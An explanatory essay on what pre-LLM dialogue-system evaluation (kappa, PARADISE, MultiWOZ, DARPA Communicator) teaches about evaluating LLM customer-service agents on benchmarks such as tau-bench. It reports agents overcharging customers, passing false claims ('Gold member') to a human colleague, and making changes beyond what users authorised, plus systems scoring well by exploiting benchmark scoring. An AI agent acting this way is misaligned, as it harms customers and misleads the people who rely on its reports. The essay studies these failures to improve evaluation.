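# What pre-LLM dialogue system evaluation can teach agentic assistant evaluation

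## Dialogue systems, LLM agents and what has to be measured

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person to help with a task such as finding a train, booking a flight or choosing a restaurant. The usual design goes back to GUS, a travel-planning program of 1977, and dominated industrial practice for over thirty years, as Jurafsky and Martin recount in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (2026). Most of the systems that researchers studied between about 1990 and 2020 worked by voice and had separate parts for understanding the user, deciding what to do and speaking. Large language models (LLMs) now do similar work. They are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to write fluent replies to almost anything. An LLM agent is an LLM with access to tools, which are functions in other software that let it search a database, change a booking or issue a refund.

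The people who built the older systems spent three decades working out how to tell whether a conversation with a machine had gone well. Their methods suited the systems they had, so whether a method carries over to agents depends on how agents differ from those systems. The easiest way to see the differences is to follow a travel request through each kind of system.

### A telephone call about a train

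In 1993 CSELT, a telecommunications laboratory in Torino, tested a telephone service for the Italian railway timetable. *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, by Danieli and Gerbino, includes a transcript of a call from a user who wants to travel from Torino to Milano in the evening.

The caller says, "I want to go from Torino to Milano." A speech recogniser compares the sound with a vocabulary of about 800 words and outputs the best-fitting word sequence. The language-understanding component searches it for phrases about train travel, tolerating gaps, and writes the meaning in a fixed notation as departure city TRENTO, arrival city MILANO. The system has mistaken Torino for Trento, which is also a city on the network.

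The notation goes to the dialogue manager, which keeps track of what the caller wants and chooses the system's next move. It chooses by following a dialogue strategy, which in most systems of the period was a flow chart that engineers drew by hand. The strategy in this system requires the caller to confirm every item with a yes or no. The system asks whether the caller wants to go from Trento to Milano, and the caller says no. Since that answer leaves open which city is wrong, the system asks about Trento alone, gets another no, asks for the departure city again, and then has the caller confirm Torino and Milano one at a time. It asks for the hour, interprets "in the evening" as 6 to 9 p.m., and has the caller confirm that too. The caller has now spoken eight times to convey three facts, and the manager queries the timetable database. A message generator turns the result into a sentence,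 and a synthesiser reads out that a train leaves Torino Porta Nuova at 7.10 p.m. and reaches Milano Centrale at 8.55.

Each of those facts fills a slot, one piece of information that the task needs, with a list of possible values. The slots for a task together make up its frame, which works like a form with blanks. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems*, shrink the train task to four slots, one of which the system fills for the caller:

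| Slot | Possible values | Who supplies the value | Torino request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | caller | Torino |
| Arrival city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | caller | Milano |
| Part of the day | morning, evening | caller | evening |
| Departure time | 6 a.m., 8 a.m., 6 p.m., 8 p.m. | system | 8 p.m. |

In this small example, a caller can make only 24 possible requests if the two cities must differ, so a tester can write down the correct final values for each beforehand. Real services were larger. *Dialogos* (Albesano, Baggia and colleagues) describes a later CSELT system with 2,983 station names, which still needed only a departure, an arrival, a date and a time.

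The task was so narrow that little could go wrong except speech recognition. The system's only action was a lookup, and an engineer could check the flow chart on paper. In the first CSELT trial, the recogniser reached a word accuracy of 52.1%, on a score that deducts for every word dropped, added or replaced. Twenty years later, *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) still put word error rates at 15% to 30% in cars and public places.

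Worse, nothing in the notation marks this kind of error, because Trento is a valid departure city. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, calls recognition errors "ubiquitous and impossible to detect reliably". Trying to correct them could cause more, because frustrated callers speak louder and stretch their syllables, which recognisers handle badly. Dialogue designers put much of their effort into this problem. The CSELT strategy above uses explicit confirmation, which is safe but slow. Implicit confirmation includes the value in the next question ("When do you want to travel to Shanghai?") and relies on the caller to object if it is wrong. Some systems chose between the two using the recogniser's confidence score, and later POMDP dialogue managers kept a probability for each thing the caller might want.

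### A flight change through an LLM agent

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) discusses a comparable request to an airline's agent: "Change my booking #123 to March 7th." The agent has the company's rules in plain text, including one that says rebooking is free within 24 hours and costs $50 otherwise.

The agent first calls a tool that fetches the booking, a $200 flight to Los Angeles on March 5. It then describes the booking to the customer, states the $50 fee and asks whether to go ahead. When the customer agrees, it calls a second tool, which changes the date in the airline's database, and reports what it has done. Cao and colleagues sort these steps into reading, writing (changing stored data) and communicating, and each can go wrong in its own way. The agent might open the record of someone who has not proved their identity, change the date before the customer agrees,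 quote a fee that appears nowhere in the rules, or report that the change was free after deducting $50.

In an LLM agent, one model interprets the request, decides what to do and writes the reply. An evaluator can still read the log of tool calls, but there is no longer a separate record, made before the decision, of how the system interpreted the request, where a value such as TRENTO would appear.

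Customers can now ask for anything in their own words, and agents can answer just as freely, with explanations, promises or advice that no list of slot values covers. Typed text prevents mishearing, but agents can still misunderstand a request. For example, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents on office work, includes a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when the thread holds two emails from Alice with that subject, so the agent cannot know which one the user means.

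The set of actions has grown as well. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Its airline half gives the agent 13 tools, which it may call in any order. Six of them can alter a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The software blocks some forbidden actions with an error, such as using a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but it allows others. For example, the baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. In the telecom tasks now in the benchmark, the user has tools too, and the agent has to talk the user through operating them (*J-tau*, 2026).

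Above all, an agent's actions change the world. The timetable service could misinform a caller, who might then miss a train, but it could not spend the caller's money. Some dialogue systems did make bookings, typically in a single step after every slot was filled. An agent can write to the database at any point in the conversation, and if the customer later says no, an email already sent cannot be recalled and a refund may not be reversible.

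### What has to be measured

Evaluators of dialogue systems asked whether users got what they wanted and how many turns, how much time and how many repairs it took. PARADISE, a framework from 1997, combined the two to predict user satisfaction. Walker and colleagues deliberately measured success separately from how the dialogue reached it. A system that confirms every city and one that confirms almost nothing count as equally successful if they end with the same slot values, and they differ only in turns, time and repairs. This separation was sensible for timetable enquiries but is less safe for an agent, because a short and pleasant interaction can include a step that does damage.

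Agent evaluations therefore have to measure whether the agent reaches the user's goal, whether it does so repeatedly, and whether anything harmful happens on the way.

Reaching the goal is task success in the old sense, judged at the end of the conversation against a stated criterion. Repetition needs its own measure because an LLM ordinarily picks its words partly at random. An agent can handle a request correctly once and mishandle the identical request later, whereas a flow chart always makes the same move given the same input. An airline with thousands of such customers cares about both success and consistency. Yao and colleagues measure consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* independent attempts.

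The harm part concerns unsafe detours, which are harmful, unauthorised or deceptive steps that an agent takes towards a goal, whether or not it reaches the goal. An agent that gives up politely has failed but has not taken an unsafe detour.

Cao and colleagues found clear errors in airline conversations that τ-bench had scored as full successes. In one, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209. The customer can see that error, at the latest on the card statement. In another, a customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred the case to a human colleague with a note that began "Gold member". The customer never saw the note, and the colleague had good reason to believe it and might have paid compensation because of it. The conversation still passed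 because the benchmark checked that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged, and the agent had done both.

Yao and colleagues had warned of this gap when they published the benchmark. They wrote that a correct final database may be necessary for a good conversation but is not sufficient, since the agent could have processed a return without asking the customer first.

Several research groups have since named parts of the same problem, but their definitions cover different cases. Cao and colleagues use the term corrupt success, and Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, use harmful success. Both terms require that the agent complete the task, so they exclude an agent that breaks something and then fails, which *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports does happen. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts every change outside what the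 user authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user asked to cancel one, without judging how bad the consequences are. This makes counting easier, since a program can compare a list of changes with a list of permissions. But it also gives a trivial overstep the same weight as a ruinous one, and misses false statements that change no record. The definition of an unsafe detour lists harm, lack of authority and deception separately because each can occur without the others.

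### Where test conversations come from

None of this can be measured without conversations, and evaluators have three ways to get them.

The oldest method is to recruit people. For its first trial CSELT paid twenty subjects who had never used a computerised telephone service, and for the second it used fifteen of its own staff. Each sat alone in a room with a page of instructions and at least four scenarios in pictures, which presumably kept callers from copying the experimenters' wording. The pictures specified the two cities but not the time of travel. Because the experimenter sets the goal, checking the outcome is easy, but the participants don't actually need a train. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, note that such controlled conditions need not resemble real use, and that evaluators later moved to crowdworkers, people who take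 small paid jobs online. Crowdworkers are plentiful, but their behaviour varies considerably. Albesano and colleagues tried an intermediate approach with 493 people across Italy, who called from homes, telephone boxes and noisy streets and chose their own cities on the third call. They still concluded that testing should move on to real users.

Systems can also be tested on real users, who have their own goals. For one public challenge, the organisers redirected evening calls about Pittsburgh bus times to the competing systems and asked callers for feedback at the end. But nobody wrote down the caller's goal beforehand, so deciding whether the caller reached it takes judgement, as Walker and colleagues point out. If an agent can charge cards, a trial on real customers also exposes them to the detours the trial is supposed to find.

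The third source is the simulated user, a program that plays the customer. Developers of dialogue systems started using simulated users when they began to let systems learn strategies by trial and error, which took more conversations than real users would supply. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer by following a written brief. One brief describes a shopper who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent never sees the brief, the shop is fictitious, and a tester can reuse the same brief as often as the budget allows.

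Evaluators can also do the reverse and simulate the machine. In a Wizard-of-Oz test, a participant talks or types to what looks like a computer, while a hidden person, the wizard, supplies some or all of the answers. John Kelley named the method at Johns Hopkins University around 1980, although others had done much the same in the 1970s. Kelley was developing a calendar program and at first wrote every reply himself. He gradually added code to handle the sentences he had collected so far, until he only had to watch.

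The method shows how people address a machine before anyone has built it, and the wizard's replies can later serve as reference answers for judging a real system. It reveals much less about how that system will fail. A wizard understands "Torino" every time unless the experimenters add errors on purpose, and a person playing an airline clerk is unlikely to charge $209 after agreeing on $69.

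## Task success: checking the outcome against the goal

Task success means that what a conversation achieved matches a key written beforehand. For the Torino request, the key consists of the four slot values Torino, Milano, evening and 8 p.m. This definition has hardly changed since the 1990s, though the contents of the key have changed a good deal. Evaluators have found more than once that a system can match a key without completing the task.

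### Kappa and the train timetable

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) calls this kind of key an attribute value matrix, where an attribute is a slot. The matrix lists only the information that the caller and the system must exchange, so the same key works for every dialogue strategy. Before then, evaluators often compared a system's replies with stored reference answers, which tied the key to a single strategy.

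To score a system, an evaluator collects many calls with known keys and tallies, for every slot, the value in the key and the value the call produced. The tallies form a confusion matrix, a grid with correct values on the diagonal. If the caller never corrects Trento to Torino, that call adds one to a cell off the diagonal. Walker and colleagues invented tallies for 100 calls to each of two timetable systems, basing them roughly on the CSELT results. Agent A confirms explicitly and Agent B implicitly. With four slots per call, Agent A gets 318 of 400 values right and Agent B gets 236, so their actual agreement with the keys, P(A), is 0.795 and 0.59 respectively.

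Some of that agreement could be luck. To remove it, Walker and colleagues used the kappa coefficient, a statistic that researchers otherwise use to check whether two people label the same data alike:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(E) is the agreement expected from guessing alone. Kappa is a system's improvement over guessing divided by the largest improvement possible, so it is 0 for a system that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

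The estimate of P(E) assumes a guesser who picks each value as often as it occurs in the keys. If a value fills *t* of the *T* entries, the guesser picks it with probability *t*/*T*, and it is the right answer with probability *t*/*T*, so it contributes (*t*/*T*)². Summed over the 14 possible values, this comes to 0.079. Both systems faced the same keys, so the figure is the same for both:

- Agent A: (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777
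- Agent B: (0.59 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.555

The correction was meant to make systems that do different tasks comparable. Raw agreement overstates how well a system does when its slots have few possible values. Agent A gets 85% of the parts of the day right and 78% of the departure cities, but the part of the day is either morning or evening, so a coin toss would get half of those right. Kappa, computed for each slot separately, is 0.70 for both, so the lower raw score for cities doesn't show that the agent is worse at them.

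Pooling every slot in one grid makes P(E) too small, as Walker and colleagues concede in a footnote, because it allows for guesses of the wrong type, such as "morning" in answer to a question about a city. Taken separately, the four slots have chance rates of 0.265, 0.255, 0.5 and 0.25, which average four times the pooled figure. Averaging the four separate kappas gives about 0.70 for Agent A and 0.41 for Agent B. Agent A still scores higher, but Agent B's score is more than a quarter lower than it was with pooling.

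They also concede that kappa doesn't measure quality. A system that offers a slow local train scores the same as one that offers an express if both match the key. They suggest using a graded version of kappa or replacing it with a success measure designed for the domain.

Two further properties matter more for agents than they did for timetable systems. First, kappa gives partial credit: a call with two of its four slots right scores 0.46, and a call with one right scores 0.19. That is reasonable when the task is to provide information, but a refund of the right amount to the wrong card shouldn't get partial credit. Second, the matrix only records what the caller and the system communicated. When Walker and colleagues extend the example to seat reservations, they add a slot for the type of request, with the values "reserve" and "purchase". A correct entry there means that the system correctly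 identified the caller's request, but the seat may not have been booked.

### Scoring on recorded conversations

In the 2010s many researchers stopped running calls for routine tests and scored their systems on stored conversations instead. The most popular collection was MultiWOZ, about 10,000 typed conversations from 2018 about trains, hotels, restaurants and four other subjects. Crowdworkers played both the user, who had a written goal, and the wizard. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, describe its two measures of success:

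- The inform rate is the share of conversations in which the last restaurant, hotel or train that the system offered meets all the user's constraints, for every subject in the goal.
- The success rate is the share in which the system also mentioned everything the user asked to know, such as a phone number or postcode.

Any restaurant that meets the constraints counts, which is more generous than a key with one right answer.

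However, the system never holds a conversation. The scoring program shows it the recorded conversation up to some point, takes its next reply, and then continues from the recording as if the system had said what the wizard said. If the system asks a sensible question of its own, it gets no answer. If it names the hotel one turn later than the wizard did, it may miss the only turn at which the name counts. The recording also hides the system's mistakes, since it often supplies the right name a moment later, whereas a live caller would have had to repair the misunderstanding.

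The scoring program also works on replies with placeholders, such as "[attraction_name] has a free entrance fee". It can check whether a reply includes a placeholder for a phone number, but giving the user a wrong number would not lower the score.

Nekvinda and Dušek re-scored 13 systems with the same scoring program, because developers had been using their own variants of it. DAMD's inform rate fell from a published 76.3% to 57.9%, while SFN's rose from 82.7% to 93.4%. Rankings also changed. UBAR led SOLOIST by 81.8% to 72.9% on published success rates, partly because UBAR's evaluation had used some of the correct answers. After re-scoring, SOLOIST led by 72.4% to 70.3%.

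The human wizards' replies scored 90.9% for success, and a system called LAVA scored 93.5%. LAVA had the correct record of the user's wishes at every turn, and it was one of three systems, all trained by trial and error, that produced the most repetitive replies. It probably scored higher because it had become very good at putting placeholders where the scoring program looked for them, not because it served users better than people did.

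The method does not work for an LLM agent. If the agent cancels a booking that the wizard kept, the recorded customer keeps discussing a booking that no longer exists. Testing an agent requires a customer who can respond to its actions and a database it can change.

### How τ-bench decides

τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues, has both. It contains 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, the latter set in a shop with 50 products and 1,000 orders. Since only the simulated user's brief contains the goal, the agent has to discover it by talking and then make whatever changes the company rules allow.

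The key for each task lists the tool calls a correct agent would make. At the end of the conversation, the scoring software runs those calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left. For some tasks, the key also includes short strings the customer needs to hear, such as a total price, and the software searches the agent's messages for them. The agent passes only if the databases match and every string is there, with no partial credit.

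As in PARADISE, only the outcome counts. But here the key describes the state of the company's records, so an agent that interprets the whole request correctly but doesn't make the change fails. The comparison covers the whole database, so an agent also fails if it changes the right reservation but cancels another by mistake.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) measured how much each of the two types of tool call affects whether a run is scored as a success. For three models, it compared the number of calls in each run with the number in a reference solution. Each missing or surplus call that writes to the database cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the domain. For calls that only read, the reduction was 1% to 19%. Some of this difference is built into the scoring, because reading a database can't change it. Still, the result depends mostly on the write calls,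 which make up only 14% to 18% of the steps in a run.

The whole scheme depends on each brief leading to exactly one correct database. Several audits have since found that many briefs did not.

### What the audits found

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a strong model in 2024, had passed 35% of the airline tasks. The empty agent can pass because some simulated customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the database should then stay unchanged. An agent that pastes the entire database into its reply does slightly better, at 40% and 9.6%, because its reply contains whatever string the software checks for.

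Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways a benchmark can go wrong. It lacks task validity if an agent can succeed without the ability under test, and it lacks outcome validity if the scoring does not track success. They describe the 38% as an overestimate of performance. That is fair for the empty agent but too harsh for a competent one. An agent that reads the rules and declines the request deserves to pass, but checking the final database can't distinguish it from the empty agent.

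Other faults lowered scores. Cuadron and colleagues found that wrong answer keys and contradictory tasks limited even a perfect agent to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail ones. One airline key included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The rules allow that only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither. One retail key required exchanging an item for itself, which the shop's rules forbid. Details that the agent needed were missing from 31 of the 50 airline briefs and 53 of the 115 retail briefs.

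Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and ran three models again. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking rose from 49.3% to 58.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 51.3% to 72.1%, and GPT-5 from 45.3% to 78.9%. GPT-5 went from the worst of the three to the best, so anyone who had relied on the original scores would have chosen the wrong model.

Princeton's *Benchmark* page now lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as faulty, and Princeton bases its main results on the other 26. In December 2025 Princeton also removed all results for one type of agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, because test tasks had leaked into the worked examples in the agent's instructions. MultiWOZ had a milder leak, since 174 of its 1,000 test goals also appear in the data that developers used to build their systems.

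### Later versions and current scores

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the airline and retail checks and adds telecom tasks that are scored differently. A telecom task counts as a success if certain statements about the final state are true, for instance that the phone's service is connected. Each task starts with something broken, such as a phone in airplane mode whose owner can't get mobile data. A program assembles the tasks from smaller faults and verifies that the problem persists until the last fix is in place, so an agent that does nothing scores zero.

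Any final state that satisfies these statements passes, however the agent and the customer reached it. But the check doesn't cover anything the statements leave out, so an agent that restores the connection and also makes an unrequested change to the customer's account could pass. A comparison of whole databases would fail that agent.

Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, released its repairs to the airline and retail tasks with τ³-bench in March 2026. According to its *τ-Bench* project page, it made more than 75 repairs, based on work by Cuadron and colleagues. Sierra removed wrong actions from the answer keys, clarified vague briefs and fixed constraints that no agent could meet.

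The older tasks no longer separate good models from very good ones. Sierra reports that leading models routinely pass 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to whichever provider runs a given model, also runs the τ²-bench airline tasks. GPT-5.1 ranked first in its results on November 20, 2026, at 80.0%. OpenRouter sensibly uses the tasks for their "high floor", to detect differences between providers that serve the same model.

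τ³-bench also added harder material. One new domain is a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, and at its launch the best model completed about 25% of the tasks. Even with the relevant documents in hand, it managed only about 40%. The other addition is voice. According to Sierra's announcement, text agents that reason before replying pass about 85% of tasks, but voice agents passed only 26% to 38% when the simulated caller had an accent, background noise and a poor line. One misheard letter in a confirmation code can stop the agent from verifying the caller, and then the rest of the task fails as well. CSELT's engineers would have recognised the problem.

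In the newest related benchmark, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), an AI developer is given a company's records and a client with requirements, and has to build the customer-service agent itself. That agent is then tested with simulated users that the developer has never seen.

### Subtracting the do-nothing rate

Kappa's own formula for chance would correct almost nothing in τ-bench. An agent that made random changes to 2,000 reservations would practically never produce the right database. The cheap strategy here is to do nothing, so the natural replacement for P(E) is the score of an agent that does nothing:

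corrected score = (score − do-nothing rate) / (1 − do-nothing rate)

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested fourteen models on the original airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, which becomes (0.54 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.26. GPT-5 passed 30% and o3 passed 20%, which become −0.13 and −0.29. A negative score means that the agent passed fewer tasks than one that never replied. (GPT-5 passed 45.3% of the same fifty tasks in the tests by Cuadron and colleagues, with different software around the model. A score describes the whole arrangement as much as the model.)

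The correction matters most when comparing domains, which is what Walker and colleagues wanted kappa for. Applied to the scores that Cuadron and colleagues obtained on the original tasks, with do-nothing rates of 38% and 6%, it gives:

| Model | Airline, raw | Airline, corrected | Retail, raw | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 21% | 73.3% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 18% | 64.3% | 62% |
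| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 12% | 77.1% | 76% |

Claude Sonnet 4's raw score is 22 points lower on airline tasks than on retail tasks. After correction, the gap is about 50 points. Part of that gap comes from the faulty airline keys, which subtraction can't fix.

The formula has its own weakness, because it treats every pass on a do-nothing task as requiring no skill. Of the 50 airline tasks, an idle agent passes 19, and the other 31 require action. Suppose one agent passes all 19 but only 8 of the 31, while another passes none of the 19 but 27 of the 31. Both score 54%, or 0.26 after correction. Yet the first completes only about a quarter of the tasks that require action, while the second does nearly everything customers ask, including what the company forbids. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would show an airline which agent it was buying, without further testing, and is better than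 any single corrected number.

The do-nothing rate also needs to be measured again after every repair. Once the answer key for the delayed flight no longer includes a certificate, an agent that does nothing also leaves the database in the correct state on that task. The 38% rate therefore can't simply be subtracted from scores on the repaired tasks.

### Refusals, changes of mind and second-best answers

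A correct refusal leaves the database in the same state as a crash or a refusal for an invented reason, so an evaluator has to read the conversation to tell them apart. τ²-bench allows a key to include a plain-language statement, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", but a person or model then has to judge whether it is true. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares the benchmark's verdicts with those of LLM judges, people, and checks made when an agent is about to change data. It would take less work to pair each forbidden request with a similar permitted one, such as the same change to a refundable ticket, and count a success only when the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing would fail every pair, as would one that agrees to everything.

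Scoring against a key written in advance also assumes that the user's goal does not change. If a caller to the timetable service decides to travel in the morning after all, PARADISE counts the change as a misunderstanding. MultiWOZ introduced some changes of plan by instructing wizards to refuse certain bookings so that users would try another time. But the database held no record of which bookings were available. Nekvinda and Dušek found that some scoring programs took the answer from the recorded dialogue and others let the system respond at random. τ-bench handles changes better, as long as they are planned in the brief. The brief can specify what the customer should ask for if the first request fails, and the key then describes the final outcome. Some of the τ³-bench repairs added missing fallbacks of this kind.

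Real customers change their minds without a script. An evaluator could treat the last request that the customer confirmed as the goal, provided the agent told the truth. If the agent wrongly says that a refund is impossible and the customer settles for a voucher, the final database matches the last confirmed request even though the customer has lost money. The evaluator should therefore check the outcome against what the customer would have asked for with correct information. Someone who knows the rules has to read the conversation to establish that.

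Finally, a task may have more than one acceptable outcome. In one of the faulty τ-bench tasks, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" and has two on file, but only one is correct in the key. An agent that charges the other card fails, although it did what the customer said. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask for keys that include every acceptable end state, much as any suitable restaurant counted toward the MultiWOZ inform rate.

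The repairs to τ-bench mostly made the briefs more specific until each allowed only one outcome. That makes the scoring fair, but it can remove a useful test. Customers sometimes say "the credit card" when they have two, and a good agent asks which one they mean. The brief could instead name the card and tell the customer to mention it only if asked. There would still be one right answer, but the agent would have to ask to be sure of it. An agent that guessed would still be right half the time, and kappa was meant to correct for that kind of luck.

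## Dialogue cost and the PARADISE performance function

A success rate doesn't measure how much effort a conversation took, and nobody could rank CSELT's two timetable systems without knowing how much that effort matters. In the 1993 trial with newcomers, Danieli and Gerbino found that callers got the information they wanted in 77.6% of calls to the system with explicit confirmation and 51.0% of calls to the system with implicit confirmation. But calls with explicit confirmation averaged 20 turns and 5 minutes 15 seconds, compared with 11 turns and 3 minutes 20 seconds for calls with implicit confirmation. With CSELT's own staff, the success rates rose to 96.6% and 83.3%, and explicit confirmation still took nearly twice as many turns.

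Confirmation doesn't account for all of the extra time. The explicit system also answered questions about train services, and it kept trying when it had trouble understanding. The implicit one referred the caller to a human operator after three failed requests to repeat. Still, a railway choosing between them would have to decide whether 27 more successful calls in every hundred are worth about two more minutes per call. Walker and colleagues pointed out that Danieli and Gerbino could not tell which mattered more, and designed PARADISE to work this out from users' ratings.

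### Combining success and costs

A dialogue cost is anything in a conversation that a designer wants to keep low. PARADISE treats each cost as a function, *c*ᵢ, that assigns a number to a conversation. Some costs measure efficiency, such as the number of utterances or the elapsed time. Others measure quality, such as the number of repairs, which are utterances meant to clear up a misunderstanding.

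Walker and colleagues count 23 utterances in the Torino call, treating each sentence of a turn as a separate utterance. Ten of them are repairs, from the question that asks only about Trento to the caller's confirmation of Milano. A similar call to the implicit system takes 10 utterances. Its only repair is the caller's "No, I want to leave from Torino in the evening", which counts as half a repair because it also supplies the time of travel.

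These numbers can't simply be subtracted from kappa, which never exceeds 1, while a long call can have 75 utterances. PARADISE therefore converts every measure to a z-score, the distance from the average in standard deviations:

N(*x*) = (*x* − mean of *x*) / standard deviation of *x*

In a test where calls average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, a call of 23 utterances has a z-score of −0.83. The performance function is then a weighted sum:

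Performance = α N(κ) − Σ *w*ᵢ N(*c*ᵢ)

The weight α sets how much success counts, and each *w*ᵢ sets how much one cost counts. Users fill in a survey after each call, and multiple linear regression finds the weights that bring the sum as close as possible to their satisfaction scores, so the evaluator does not choose the weights. Every measure is in standard deviations, so a measure with a weight of 0.8 counts twice as much as one with a weight of 0.4. Satisfaction is a disputable target, but using it lets an experiment settle the railway's dilemma.

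### Sixteen invented callers

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for sixteen users, eight for each system. As before, Agent A confirms explicitly and Agent B implicitly. The averages are:

| | Satisfaction | Kappa | Utterances | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2.0 | 0.83 | 49.5 | 27.0 |
| Agent B | 3.5 | 0.66 | 27.8 | 10.1 |

The first regression uses kappa, utterances and repairs to predict satisfaction. Only kappa and repairs turn out to be significant predictors, so Walker and colleagues drop utterances and fit the function again:

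Performance = 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs)

These two measures explain 92% of the variance in users' satisfaction ratings. Agent A's average score is −0.44 and Agent B's is 0.44. Agent A gains about 0.10 from its higher kappa but loses 0.54 through its repairs. A t-test on the difference between the two averages gives p < 0.07. The usual threshold is 0.05, so even here Walker and colleagues could report only a trend in favour of Agent B.

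The example shows how the arithmetic works, but not how a system should confirm a city, because its invented repair counts run opposite to the CSELT results. Danieli and Gerbino classed 10% of turns in explicit calls and 27% in implicit calls as corrections, or roughly two turns per explicit call and three per implicit call. They defined corrections somewhat differently from Walker and colleagues, but if repairs were counted by Danieli and Gerbino's definition, the same weights would have favoured explicit confirmation on both terms.

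### Scoring part of a conversation

The function can also score a single stretch of a call. Walker and colleagues label each utterance with the slots it serves, so an evaluator can pick out, for instance, every stretch in which a system corrects the departure city. Agent A has a kappa of 0.70 on that slot, a z-score of 0.71, and needs six repair utterances on average, a z-score of 0.72. Agent B's z-scores are −0.71 and −0.94. With the weights from the whole calls, this gives:

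- Agent A: 0.40 × 0.71 − 0.78 × 0.72 = −0.28
- Agent B: 0.40 × (−0.71) − 0.78 × (−0.94) = 0.45

A designer could therefore test two changes in one trial, such as a new way to correct city names and a new way to read out departure times, and score each separately.

This assumes that weights fitted to ratings of whole calls also hold for their parts, which Walker and colleagues say still needed testing. The assumption is riskier for agents, because a step that seems to improve one part of a conversation may cause harm later. For example, skipping an identity check makes that part of the conversation shorter and smoother.

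### The Communicator evaluations

The largest test of PARADISE with real callers came from Communicator, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to develop spoken travel-planning systems. *DARPA Communicator*, by Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, reports on the programme's 2001 evaluation. Eight companies, universities and research institutes, including AT&T, IBM and MIT, kept their systems available on a toll-free number for six months.

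The callers each made at least six trips a year and used one assigned system. All called to plan four real trips. Some also completed six fixed tasks, which they heard as recordings so that they would not copy the wording of a written description. One task was to fly from Boston to Detroit and on to San Francisco with Northwest Airlines, with a compact car and a downtown hotel room in Detroit. Callers received a bonus for completing an itinerary. The evaluation produced 1,242 conversations with complete records: 694 about real trips, 350 about complex fixed trips and 198 about simple round trips.

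Task completion had three levels, based on what callers said they needed and whether they thought they had got it. A call scored 2 if it completed the flights and any car and hotel arrangements, 1 if it completed only the flights, and 0 if it completed nothing. About 26% of calls scored 2, 56% scored 1 and 19% scored 0. Two of the systems could not book cars or hotels and never scored 2, though many of their callers presumably wanted only a flight. A flight-only trip seems to have scored 1 even when the caller got everything they needed. If so, the measure partly reflects how many kinds of booking the trip required.

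For satisfaction, callers rated their agreement with five statements, such as "I found the system easy to understand in this conversation", from 1 to 5. The sum of the ratings was the target of the regression, which gave these coefficients:

| Measure | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Task duration | −0.44 |
| System words per turn | 0.41 |
| Task completion | 0.32 |
| Sentence error rate | −0.17 |
| Overlaps between caller and system | −0.15 |
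| Caller's words per turn | 0.04 |

Together, these measures explained only 27% of the variance in callers' satisfaction.

The second-largest coefficient, for the length of system turns, is also hard to interpret because callers were more satisfied when turns were longer, although long turns would seem to be a cost. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues suggest that the longest turns present an itinerary, so a high average shows that the caller got far enough to hear one. When they removed this measure, task completion became the strongest predictor, as expected if their explanation is right, but the variance explained fell to 19%. An earlier result counts against the explanation. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2001), Walker, Passonneau and Boland replaced turn length with a direct measure of how much flight information the system presented,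 and that measure did not predict satisfaction.

The results for individual systems show why it is risky to weight duration so heavily. System 6, one of the two that could not book cars or hotels, had significantly more satisfied callers than system 3, which scored 2 in 41% of calls. System 3 misrecognised more sentences, which may account for the difference. But the missing functions also made complex calls to system 6 about as short as simple ones, and the fitted function gives shorter calls higher scores. An LLM agent that handles half of a request quickly and never mentions the other half could benefit in the same way.

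### TOOT, ELVIS and the value of time

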